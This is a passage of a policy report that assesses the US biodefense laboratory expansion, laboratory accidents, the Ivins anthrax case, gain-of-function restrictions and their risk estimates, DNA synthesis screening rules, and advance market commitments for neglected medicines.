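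The expansion was deliberate, but nobody planned it as a whole. Each agency judged its own needs and built what Congress would fund. In 2009, GAO found that no agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had, and none was responsible for assessing their combined risk. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reported that there was still no assessment of national need.

### The insider

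Bruce Ivins, the scientist whom the FBI accused, had worked for 28 years at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He had helped develop an anthrax vaccine for US troops, and the FBI consulted him early in its investigation. He kept his security clearance while the investigation continued, and he passed a lie detector test that covered the attacks. The Army barred him from its high-containment laboratories in November 2007, at about the same time as its screening program for reliable staff certified him. He died of a drug overdose in July 2008, before any trial.

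The FBI's evidence included a genetic match between the mailed spores and a flask in his care, late nights in the laboratory that he could not adequately explain, and samples that investigators believed he had falsified. In 2011 a National Academies committee found the genetic evidence consistent with the FBI's account, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The rest of the evidence was circumstantial, and the case never went to trial. If the FBI was wrong, the best-known example of insider risk is mistaken, although the Army's controls were still too weak to rule out such a theft.

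The FBI also pointed to pressure on Ivins over a troubled anthrax vaccine that he considered essential. The letters did win support for such work, and that may have been his aim if he sent them.

GAO noted that, even assuming Ivins was guilty, he was one rogue insider in about 60 years, during which several thousand people had similar opportunities. A single case is a poor basis for concluding that the risk was very small, because the 95% confidence interval runs from one attack every 11 years to one in more than 2,000 years. The expansion also gave more people access, so the rate after 2001 may be higher than the historical one.

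Since 2002, US law has required the FBI to check anyone who wants access to select agents against criminal, immigration and security databases. The program denied access to 18 people in 2024. These checks can catch someone with a criminal record, but they are much less likely to catch a respected scientist who already has a security clearance. A federal advisory board on biosecurity found little evidence that more intrusive screening could predict who would become a threat, and some scientists told GAO that such screening would damage morale.

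Stock records have a similar weakness. Bacteria multiply, so a laboratory cannot track them by quantity, and a trace amount could go missing without leaving a gap in the records. The program received no reports of theft in 2024, which is reassuring but does not prove that nobody took anything.

### Accidents

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to colleagues whose laboratories were not equipped for live anthrax. The staff thought the bacteria were dead, but some may have survived. The CDC offered antibiotics to dozens of employees, and none became ill. On 11 July it stopped shipping its most hazardous biological materials while it reviewed its procedures. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that on 16 July GAO again described oversight of high-containment laboratories as fragmented and dependent on self-policing.

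The Defense Department had the same problem on a larger scale. In May 2015 a private laboratory found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Investigators learned that Dugway had been sending out such samples for about a decade. By July they had traced them to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries, and later counts were higher. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Researchers wanted the samples for work such as developing tests to detect an attack, so defensive research had helped spread the hazard. The Pentagon had almost a year after the CDC incident to check its own samples, but it did not catch the mistake.

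If each laboratory is as safe as before, more laboratories will tend to have more accidents in total. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one serious accident a year is then about 4 percent with 415 laboratories and about 13 percent with 1,362. The true rate could differ between old and new laboratories, because new buildings may contain pathogens better but new staff may make more mistakes. GAO found in 2009 that nobody knew how old and new laboratories compared.

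The official data record many small incidents and very little harm. The Federal Select Agent Program uses "release" to mean exposures inside a laboratory as well as escapes from one. It received 158 reports of releases in 2020 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2022). Of these, 134 involved possible exposure of workers, and 483 people received medical assessment, tests or preventive drugs. In 2024 there were 273 reports, but no release caused illness or death, or spread beyond a laboratory. The increase might be due to more accidents, better reporting or a return to normal work after the pandemic.

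A year without an escape is weak evidence that escapes are rare, because by the usual 95 percent standard it is compatible with a true average of up to three escapes a year. Ten such years would still be compatible with about one escape every three years. Some incidents also go unreported. Texas A&M University, for example, failed to tell the CDC about workers' exposures to select agents in 2006.

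Regulation alone does not prevent escapes either. Britain requires laboratories to get official permission before working with dangerous animal pathogens, but foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in 2007.

The anthrax incidents of 2014 and 2015 could have killed people but could not have started a pandemic, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. Most of the catastrophic risk probably comes from the much smaller number of laboratories that work with contagious pathogens, including those whose experiments fall under gain-of-function rules.

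### Suspicion among rivals

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but allows work on pathogens for protection. The convention has no inspectors to check whether a country's work is protective. The National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) notes that defensive research can be difficult to tell from offensive research.

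On 4 September 2001, two weeks before the first anthrax letters were mailed, the *New York Times* disclosed three secret US projects. In one, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet-designed biological bomb, without a pathogen inside. In another, the Pentagon built a small production plant from equipment sold commercially, to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and made only harmless bacteria in it. The third was a plan to recreate an altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the US vaccine worked against it.

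US officials said all three projects were defensive, because a country has to understand a threat before it can prepare for it. The bomb was the hardest to justify, because the convention allows countries to keep pathogens in amounts that protective work justifies but makes no similar exception for weapons or delivery equipment "designed to use such agents" for hostile purposes. Critics took this to mean that a country may not build a biological bomb for any reason. Supporters replied that a copy built for testing was not designed for hostile use.

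Secrecy made the dispute worse. The United States had left the projects out of the annual declarations that members of the convention make to build trust. In July 2001 it had also rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and could expose defense and business secrets.

After the 2001 anthrax letters, the Department of Homeland Security built a new center at Fort Detrick, the Army's biodefense base in Maryland, partly to study what attackers could do. In 2004 James Leonard, who had led the US negotiators on the Biological Weapons Convention, and two other specialists warned that some of the planned research could amount to weapons development forbidden by the convention.

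The Soviet case is a reason to take the concern seriously. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. Their disbelief helped them justify a program that employed tens of thousands of people, though the program might have continued without it.

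Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), think a new arms race is very unlikely. They count ten countries with offensive programs at the peak in the late 1970s. In April 2025 the US government said that Russia and North Korea had such programs and raised concerns about Iran and China, which would make four at most. Cross and Carus attribute the decline mainly to the weapons' limited military usefulness. They also note that although Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States of running secret weapons laboratories, no other country is known to have started a program in response.

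Cross and Carus argue persuasively that there was no large arms race, but their case is weaker evidence against smaller reactions. They themselves stress that intelligence agencies can rarely detect a small program, and that the United States badly underestimated even the enormous Soviet one. If a rival expanded its own research because of US biodefense, the change might go unnoticed.

The diplomatic harm is easier to see. In 2022 Russia took its accusations about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine to the UN Security Council under the convention's complaint procedure, and only China voted with it. Russia might well have made the accusations anyway, but secret projects make such claims harder to dismiss.

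### Help against natural outbreaks

Smallpox research is the best evidence that the expansion sped up the development of a defense. The mpox vaccine that took so long to reach the DRC began as a safer smallpox vaccine for use after an attack. By 2005 the NIH had received $120 million to scale up production of this type of vaccine, according to Sell and Watson. Smallpox no longer exists outside two laboratories, so there was almost no ordinary market for a new vaccine. Without biodefense money, the vaccine would probably have arrived much later or not at all.

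Biodefense agencies also supported two antibody treatments for Zaire ebolavirus. In a trial in the DRC that began in 2018, about a third of patients given either treatment died, compared with half of those given an older antibody treatment. The same concern about biological threats led DARPA and BARDA to fund mRNA vaccines early on.

The government also bought finished medicines. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* counts 11 added to the emergency stockpile through Project BioShield, the government's program for buying them. Their value against an attack is harder to judge, because there has been no known biological attack on the scale of the anthrax letters since 2001. Such attacks were also extremely rare before the expansion, so their absence since then is not evidence that the expansion worked.

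State laboratories improved quickly. Only 12 of the 38 states in a 1998 survey had a public health laboratory at biosafety level 3, but all 50 states had one by March 2009. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes public health laboratories hiring staff, buying equipment and extending their hours, but calls the surge in spending brief. In August 2014 the US regulator authorized a Pentagon-developed Ebola test for emergency use. The next month the Texas state laboratory was able to test the first patient diagnosed with Ebola in the United States.

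The network did less well in February 2020, when the CDC sent state laboratories a faulty COVID-19 test and many of them could not test patients for weeks. Other parts of the expansion were more useful that year. Scientists at the NIH's laboratories in Montana, where a level 4 laboratory had opened by 2009, tested the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine in monkeys before large human trials began.

Funding for local preparedness had already fallen by then. The 2014 budget request for the CDC's state and local program was 30 percent below the program's 2002 funding, and the request for hospital preparedness was 46 percent below its 2006 level. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) reports that a 43-day lapse in federal funding also limited its oversight work in the fall of 2025.

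### Was it the best use of the money?

Many scientists doubted the new priorities from the start. In *Bioterrorism Research*, the Stanford microbiologist Stanley Falkow told Miller that the focus on bioterrorism had upset him. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to the NIH's director, complaining that grants to study likely bioweapons had crowded out research on germs that caused far more disease. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favors more spending on prevention, calculated that efforts to stop people from acquiring or using biological weapons had received less than 2 percent of federal bioweapons-related funding since 2001.

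Defenders answered that most of the money was new and would not otherwise have gone to microbiology. In *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (2002), Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute, reported that the 2003 budget proposed $4 billion for the institute, $1.5 billion more than the year before. He argued that studying how a likely weapon causes disease would also help against natural infections. The Ebola treatments and the mpox vaccine support his argument, but the same money might have achieved at least as much if the institute had spent it directly on natural diseases.

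A rough calculation shows why the dispute is hard to settle. The United States spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biodefense in 2012. If a saved life is worth $10 million, the spending would pay for itself by saving 560 American lives a year. But if it also created a 1-in-1,800 chance each year of a laboratory accident that started a pandemic and killed a million Americans, the expected deaths would be about 560 a year, which would cancel the benefit. Both the number of lives saved and the accident risk are assumptions, and existing accident data cannot distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,800 from one a hundred times smaller.

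The most useful data for narrowing the range would be the number of accidents per laboratory-year, with separate rates for contagious pathogens, new laboratories and different kinds of work. Nobody can calculate these rates from the published reports. More than half of the 2020 reports came from organizations that were not registered with the program, and GAO found in 2009 that nobody knew how many level 3 laboratories operated outside it. The CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) shows that the program did not publish annual data until June 2016, so the years of fastest growth are missing.

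Serious accidents are too rare to measure directly, so researchers would also need records of near misses, such as a torn glove or a failed airflow alarm, and of how often the next safeguard worked. Laboratories are more likely to report near misses honestly to a body that neither funds nor punishes them, as airline pilots in the United States do through a confidential system run by NASA. To judge the benefits, researchers could compare how soon tests and treatments became available for pathogens on the biodefense priority list and for similar ones left off it. Zaire ebolavirus had a vaccine and two antibody treatments by the end of 2020, while Bundibugyo virus still had no vaccine when it began to spread in 2026.

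## Has restraint on gain-of-function research worked?

Restraint has delayed some gain-of-function research, but nobody can show that it has made a pandemic less likely. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, and the dispute is about the small part that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. A virus from one of these experiments might start a pandemic, unlike the anthrax that the CDC and the Pentagon mishandled.

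The conditions for restraint were fairly good. Sandberg found that restrictions tend to work when few people want a technology and a single authority makes the decision. Only a few laboratories did gain-of-function research, and the NIH funded much of it, including some done abroad.

### From the bird flu papers to a funding ban

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed its mind in March 2012. Both papers appeared that year, so later limits on experiments could not prevent their publication.

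| Measure | Research covered | Projects stopped or reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' moratorium, January 2012 to January 2013 | Experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily | Unknown |
| US funding pause, October 2014 to December 2017 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious | 21 stopped at first, 10 of them later exempted |
| US health department's review framework, from December 2017 | Department-funded work with enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Three reviewed by early 2023 |
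| US policy of May 2024 | A longer list of dangerous pathogens, plus any that an experiment might give pandemic potential | Little time to have an effect |
| Executive order of May 2025 | Federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" | 40 suspended |
| US policy of July 2026 | Seven kinds of outcome, with any pathogen | The same 40 still suspended |

Thirty-nine influenza researchers voluntarily agreed to pause gain-of-function research for 60 days, and the moratorium ended up lasting a year. It applied only to those who signed and did not cover other viruses.

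The 2014 pause followed a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, including the CDC's anthrax incident. The government stopped awarding new grants for the gain-of-function research it covered and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Five of the ten projects it later exempted concerned MERS, and some of those were meant to let researchers test vaccines and drugs in animals. The pause had therefore covered protective work as well as the experiments that worried people.

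Under the 2017 framework, the health department reviewed very few projects. Little research may have been dangerous enough to qualify, but the funding agencies also decided which projects to refer, and the framework exempted surveillance and vaccine production. By early 2019 the department had approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. For the two teams that started the dispute, the main effect of the pause and the review was a delay of about four years.

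Two cases show how much oversight depended on definitions and on who was paying. The NIH did not refer a grant that supported bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology for further review, because it judged that the viruses were not known to infect people. In 2022 Boston University tested a modified form of the COVID-19 virus in mice without asking the NIH first. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to ask.

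It remains unresolved whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or spread to people from wild or farmed animals. The dispute still changed policy, because it turned a specialist argument about influenza into a political one about whether US money had supported dangerous work in China. The 2024 policy widened the range of research under review and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to replace it within 120 days and to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices the agency issued in May and June 2025 to carry out the order.

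The replacement policy came more than ten months late. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit prohibition on such research.

### What the 2026 policy covers

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that is meant to produce, does produce or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the work could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat, and recreating an extinct one. The ban covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that living things normally use. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such work, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and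 notes that it would rule out experiments like those of 2011.

Research that only has the potential for such an outcome can still get funding if an independent review body finds that it falls outside the ban. Funding can therefore depend on whether an experiment poses a "substantial risk" of the outcome or only has the potential for it. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* notes that neither term is defined by a list of pathogens. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". A list is easier to follow, but it misses any pathogen that nobody thought to include. The new approach can cover those pathogens, but a researcher may not know until late in the process whether an experiment is allowed.

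About half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) in the Chinese science magazine 科技导报. In the same article, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, warns that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other specialists say the limits could leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks. By its own terms, the policy does not prohibit essential vaccines and treatments, but researchers who fear losing federal funding for up to five years may avoid work that is allowed.

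The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days for the guidance and another 180, so the guidance is due by either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Some of the suspended work may turn out to be permissible, but by then it will have been delayed for well over a year.

The largest remaining gap is privately funded research. The policy states that stopping all such research by US organizations would take further legislation. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must report privately funded work of this kind every year, while one that receives none is only encouraged to adopt similar controls. Purely computational research is also outside the ban unless it involves a country or organization "of concern". Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls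 for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor biological research that uses AI.

A US ban has limited reach abroad too. The 2014 pause affected a laboratory in Rotterdam because the NIH was funding its work. The new policy ends US funding for any life sciences research in countries of concern, and for other countries it requires a check that their oversight meets US standards. This keeps US money out of weakly supervised laboratories, but when the United States withdraws a grant, it also loses the right to ask questions and impose conditions. Another government can fund the same experiment under its own rules.

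### Would the experiments help to prevent a pandemic?

Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that viruses evolving in nature are more dangerous than the experiments. If scientists know which changes would let an animal virus spread among people, surveillance teams can look for those changes and vaccine makers can prepare for the most threatening strains. In 2012 Anthony Fauci of the NIH wrote that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature, and that the need to stay ahead of that threat was a primary reason to do research that might look risky.

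The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson replies to him in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the H5N1 work began, and that the work could not predict the next pandemic, which came from a coronavirus. But one failed prediction is weak evidence against a whole method, and preparing for H5N1 was reasonable, since it has since spread among dairy cattle.

A more practical objection is that knowing which mutations are dangerous helps only if someone sequences the virus in time and then acts. Bundibugyo virus spread for about three months in 2026 before anyone identified it. Where testing is that weak, a better list of dangerous mutations would add little. A mutation's effect can also depend on the rest of the virus's genome, so a result from one strain may not hold for another.

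Gain-of-function experiments are worthwhile only if they reduce the danger from natural pandemics by more than the danger they add. Fauci's comparison with nature does not establish this either, even if natural pandemics are far more likely than laboratory ones.

Critics also think safer research could provide most of the benefits. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, 2014) recommends studying parts of viruses that cannot cause an infection, comparing viruses that have already infected people, and developing vaccines that protect against many strains. The work on the MERS spike, for example, required only a single protein, not a more dangerous virus.

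These alternatives have limits. Studying an isolated protein cannot show whether a complete virus would spread through the air between mammals, and in 2011 some influenza experts doubted that H5N1 could ever do so. The ferret experiments were strong evidence that it could. Restraint therefore gives up some knowledge, and people disagree about how much that knowledge would change what anyone does before a pandemic.

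### Two estimates of the accident risk

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) estimated the risk of an accident in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. US laboratories at biosafety level 3 that handled select agents had reported four infections among their workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one such infection would lead to worldwide spread at 5 to 60 percent. They multiplied the two figures:

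0.2% × 5% = 0.01% a year

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1% a year

On these figures, a laboratory working with a contagious new influenza virus would start a pandemic about once every 1,000 to 10,000 years. Multiplying that rate by the number of people who might die gives an estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that average figures for level 3 laboratories did not apply to his own, which had extra equipment and procedures to protect its staff. He estimated that work there would cause less than one pandemic every 33 billion years.

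| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | Record of US level 3 laboratories | Much less likely, because of his laboratory's added protections |
| The infection spreads widely | 5 to 60 percent | Much less likely, because staff would receive drugs and go into isolation |
| Pandemics | One in 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years | Less than one in 33 billion years |

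The two results differ by a factor of at least three million. Nearly all of the gap comes from how much Fouchier lowered his risk estimate to account for his laboratory's safeguards. Chance variation in the accident data explains very little of it. With only four infections, the 95 percent confidence interval for the infection rate runs from about 0.05 to 0.5 percent a year, a tenfold range. The range for the likelihood of worldwide spread is twelvefold.

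Some reduction is reasonable, because the four infections came from a wide variety of laboratories and pathogens, and a well-run influenza laboratory may be much safer than average. A virus that spreads between ferrets might also spread poorly between people. But multiplying several large reductions together is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose drugs and isolation each stop 90 percent of infections from spreading when someone notices the exposure. Together they would stop 99 percent of those infections if their failures were otherwise unrelated. If one exposure in five goes unnoticed, however, the two together cannot stop more than 80 percent of all infections.

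SARS infections in laboratories also make Fouchier's figure hard to believe. Laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus in 2003 and 2004, and in Beijing it spread to people outside the laboratory.

The true risk for a good laboratory could well be ten or a hundred times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and still matter a great deal. If each laboratory had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the expected deaths would be 100 per laboratory per year. The research would have to save more lives than that to be worth the risk. By Fouchier's estimate, even a pandemic that killed a billion people would add only 0.03 expected deaths a year, and almost any scientific benefit would justify the work.

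### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Governments can also restrain research through the companies that supply laboratories. Many researchers order custom DNA from such companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and can delay or refuse the order. Screening doesn't require anyone to judge the merits of an experiment, and most customers barely notice it. However, it is meant to prevent misuse and does nothing to prevent accidents in legitimate laboratories whose orders have been approved.

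The gene synthesis industry began screening orders on its own initiative. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates concern about gene synthesis to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organizations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and gene synthesis companies used it voluntarily. Many of the large companies still screen by choice.

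In April 2024, a US framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it. The new policy arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

| Place | Main rule in 2026 | Who must use screened suppliers |
|---|---|---|
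| United States | Policy of 5 November, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
| United Kingdom | Official guidance | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed European Biotech Act | No EU-wide duty unless the proposal becomes law |

Under the US policy, recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) describes several improvements on the 2024 framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening systems, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized. Suppliers must keep records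 for at least eight years.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories and companies. Suppliers that serve both covered and privately funded customers may screen everyone, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to bear the cost. Older benchtop machines are another gap because the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts NIST will have enough money to do its part on time.

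Britain may go further and make screening a legal duty. Ministers were considering this in August 2026, and it could require suppliers to establish that their customers are legitimate, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission's proposal for the Biotech Act describes national screening rules as "divergent or absent". White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* notes that the proposal would cover benchtop machines as well as high-risk products. The proposal was still in the legislative process in April 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

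Nobody has good figures for how many orders companies screen worldwide. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set a target of more than 80 percent of companies screening both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even 80 percent might protect less than it seems to, because harmful orders would not be spread evenly among suppliers.

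China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends putting synthesis screening on the agenda of talks between the two governments. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could also spread screening through trade, because foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep their American customers. That would require a rule that covers the whole US market.

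Screening looks like good value, though the estimates depend heavily on guesses about rare attacks. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. If attacks were four times less likely than the analysis assumed, the benefits would fall to about 88 pence per pound, less than the cost. If attacks were more likely, for instance because AI had made pathogens easier to design, the benefits would be larger. Free screening software has also made compliance cheaper.

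Industry support for mandatory synthesis screening is unusually strong. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, asked for mandatory screening in the United States. A mandate benefits manufacturers that already pay for screening because their competitors have to pay for it too, whereas virologists who lose a grant under the gain-of-function rules get nothing in return.

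A bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would make screening mandatory for every gene synthesis company that sells to US customers (Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*). The House of Representatives has its own bipartisan bill. In November 2026 NTI urged Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in its next term. Until Congress acts, a future president can rewrite the screening policy as easily as Trump replaced the last one.

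## Can promised purchases produce the medicines that markets neglect?

Promised purchases can get neglected medicines made and delivered, especially when the product is nearly finished. There is much less evidence that these promises lead to inventions, because governments and donors have mostly promised to buy medicines that companies were already developing.

### Why companies stay away

A medicine for an emergency stockpile often has only one large customer, the government, and may never be needed. Once a company has paid for the research and the factory, the government can offer a price that covers production and little else. Companies that expect this may never invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) uses a formal model to show that a buyer can solve it by committing, before the company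 invests, to pay for the product.

New antibiotics sell badly for another reason. Bacteria become resistant to a drug as doctors use it, so hospitals hold the best new antibiotics in reserve and prescribe older, cheaper ones first. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* says that ideally companies would develop new antibiotics but release them only when patients needed them. But a company that charges by the dose earns nothing from a drug that is held in reserve.

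Companies often judge such a project by its net present value, which is what they expect to earn minus what they expect to spend, with later sums discounted because money now is worth more than money later. Suppose an antibiotic needs another $200 million of development, all spent today, and has a 60 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the company sells it from year 6 to year 15 and earns C million dollars a year after running costs. With a discount rate of 10 percent:

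NPV = −200 + 0.6 × (C/1.1⁶ + C/1.1⁷ + … + C/1.1¹⁵) ≈ −200 + 2.29C

The table compares ordinary sales with a guaranteed annual payment that replaces them. All the figures are invented.

| | Ordinary sales | Guaranteed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $40 million | $150 million |
| Yearly running costs | $25 million | $25 million |
| Yearly earnings (C) | $15 million | $125 million |
| Present value of earnings, allowing for failure | $34 million | $286 million |
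| Net present value | −$166 million | +$86 million |

The company would need a guaranteed payment of about $112 million a year to break even.

A research grant could also make the project worthwhile. If taxpayers paid the whole $200 million, the company would come out $34 million ahead with ordinary sales. But if sales reached only $10 million a year, they would not cover the $25 million in running costs, and the company would lose money for as long as it kept the drug on the market, however much research funding it had received.

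### Achaogen

The California company Achaogen ran into this problem with plazomicin, an antibiotic for serious infections that resist other drugs. BARDA, the US agency for emergency medicines, contributed more than $100 million to the drug's development. The US regulator approved plazomicin in June 2018 for complicated urinary tract infections. Sales for the rest of that year were less than $1 million. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019 and sold its assets for about $16 million. A few months later, the WHO added plazomicin to its list of essential medicines.

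Push funding had produced a drug that worked, but Achaogen then had to pay for manufacturing, sales staff and further studies with almost no income. The company also failed partly because the regulator had declined to approve plazomicin for bloodstream infections, a use that would have widened its market, and because doctors could choose competing new antibiotics. A guaranteed payment might have kept the company in business, but a careful buyer might have decided that plazomicin was worth only a small one. The drug survived because the Indian company Cipla bought most of the rights.

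### The pneumococcal commitment

An advance market commitment is a promise to subsidize purchases of a product that meets set standards, usually in return for a limit on its price. The largest early test was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the WHO estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion that year, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the program in 2009.

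*Advance Market Commitments* (2020), by Kremer, Levin and Snyder, gives the fullest account of how the commitment worked. All three helped to design it. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply 30 million a year for ten years, 15 percent of that need, earned 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, paid as a top-up on its early doses. In return, it could charge no more than $3.50 a dose. The top-up averaged 75 cents a dose across the contract's 300 million doses.

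Tying the money to promised capacity solved a problem with simpler subsidies. If donors had instead added a bonus to each dose, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, though more slowly.

GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year in 2010 and promised more in later rounds. By 2016 Gavi was distributing over 160 million doses a year, enough for more than 50 million children, and the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues report an estimate of 700,000 lives saved by 2020. Fewer than half of the target children were covered in 2018, largely because India had started late and in only five states.

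The vaccines were clearly valuable, but how much the commitment contributed is less clear. One pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries when donors made their pledge, and versions covering the strains common in poor countries were in late trials, so the commitment probably did little to speed up their invention. Its main purpose was to get companies to build enough capacity to supply poor countries. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when those countries would have received the vaccines without the commitment, or at what price.

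The rotavirus vaccine offers a rough comparison, because Gavi bought it over a similar period without such a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

This evidence is useful, but it rests on a single comparison. Rotavirus vaccine had worse shortages, which might reflect the lack of a commitment or problems particular to that vaccine. The measure also divides coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide, so slow progress in richer countries makes progress in Gavi countries look faster. *Unjournal Evals*, which summarizes outside reviews of the analysis, recommends further robustness checks on its estimates. The commitment probably sped up supply, but the five-year figure is too uncertain to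 establish by how much.

A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 and reportedly planned to charge $2 a dose. The money that Gavi had held back for later suppliers may have encouraged the institute, but it also received substantial push funding. In *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) also examine the purchase promises in Operation Warp Speed. They see strong potential in such commitments but think they need other measures alongside them.

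### Project BioShield

The US Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 to buy medicines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. It set aside $5.6 billion over ten years, so that companies would know the money was there before they invested. The government would pay mainly on delivery.

The first large contract failed. In November 2004 the health department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had to finance most of the remaining development itself. The regulator put a trial on hold over doubts about the vaccine's stability, VaxGen missed its deadline, and the department canceled the contract in December 2006. Paying only on delivery saved taxpayers most of the money, but the country did not get the new vaccine and kept buying the old one. GAO later concluded that the department had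 signed the contract before the vaccine was mature enough.

Congress responded in 2006 by creating BARDA to fund late-stage development and by allowing the government to pay companies part of the price as they reached milestones. From then on, BioShield combined funding for development (push) with promises to buy the finished product (pull).

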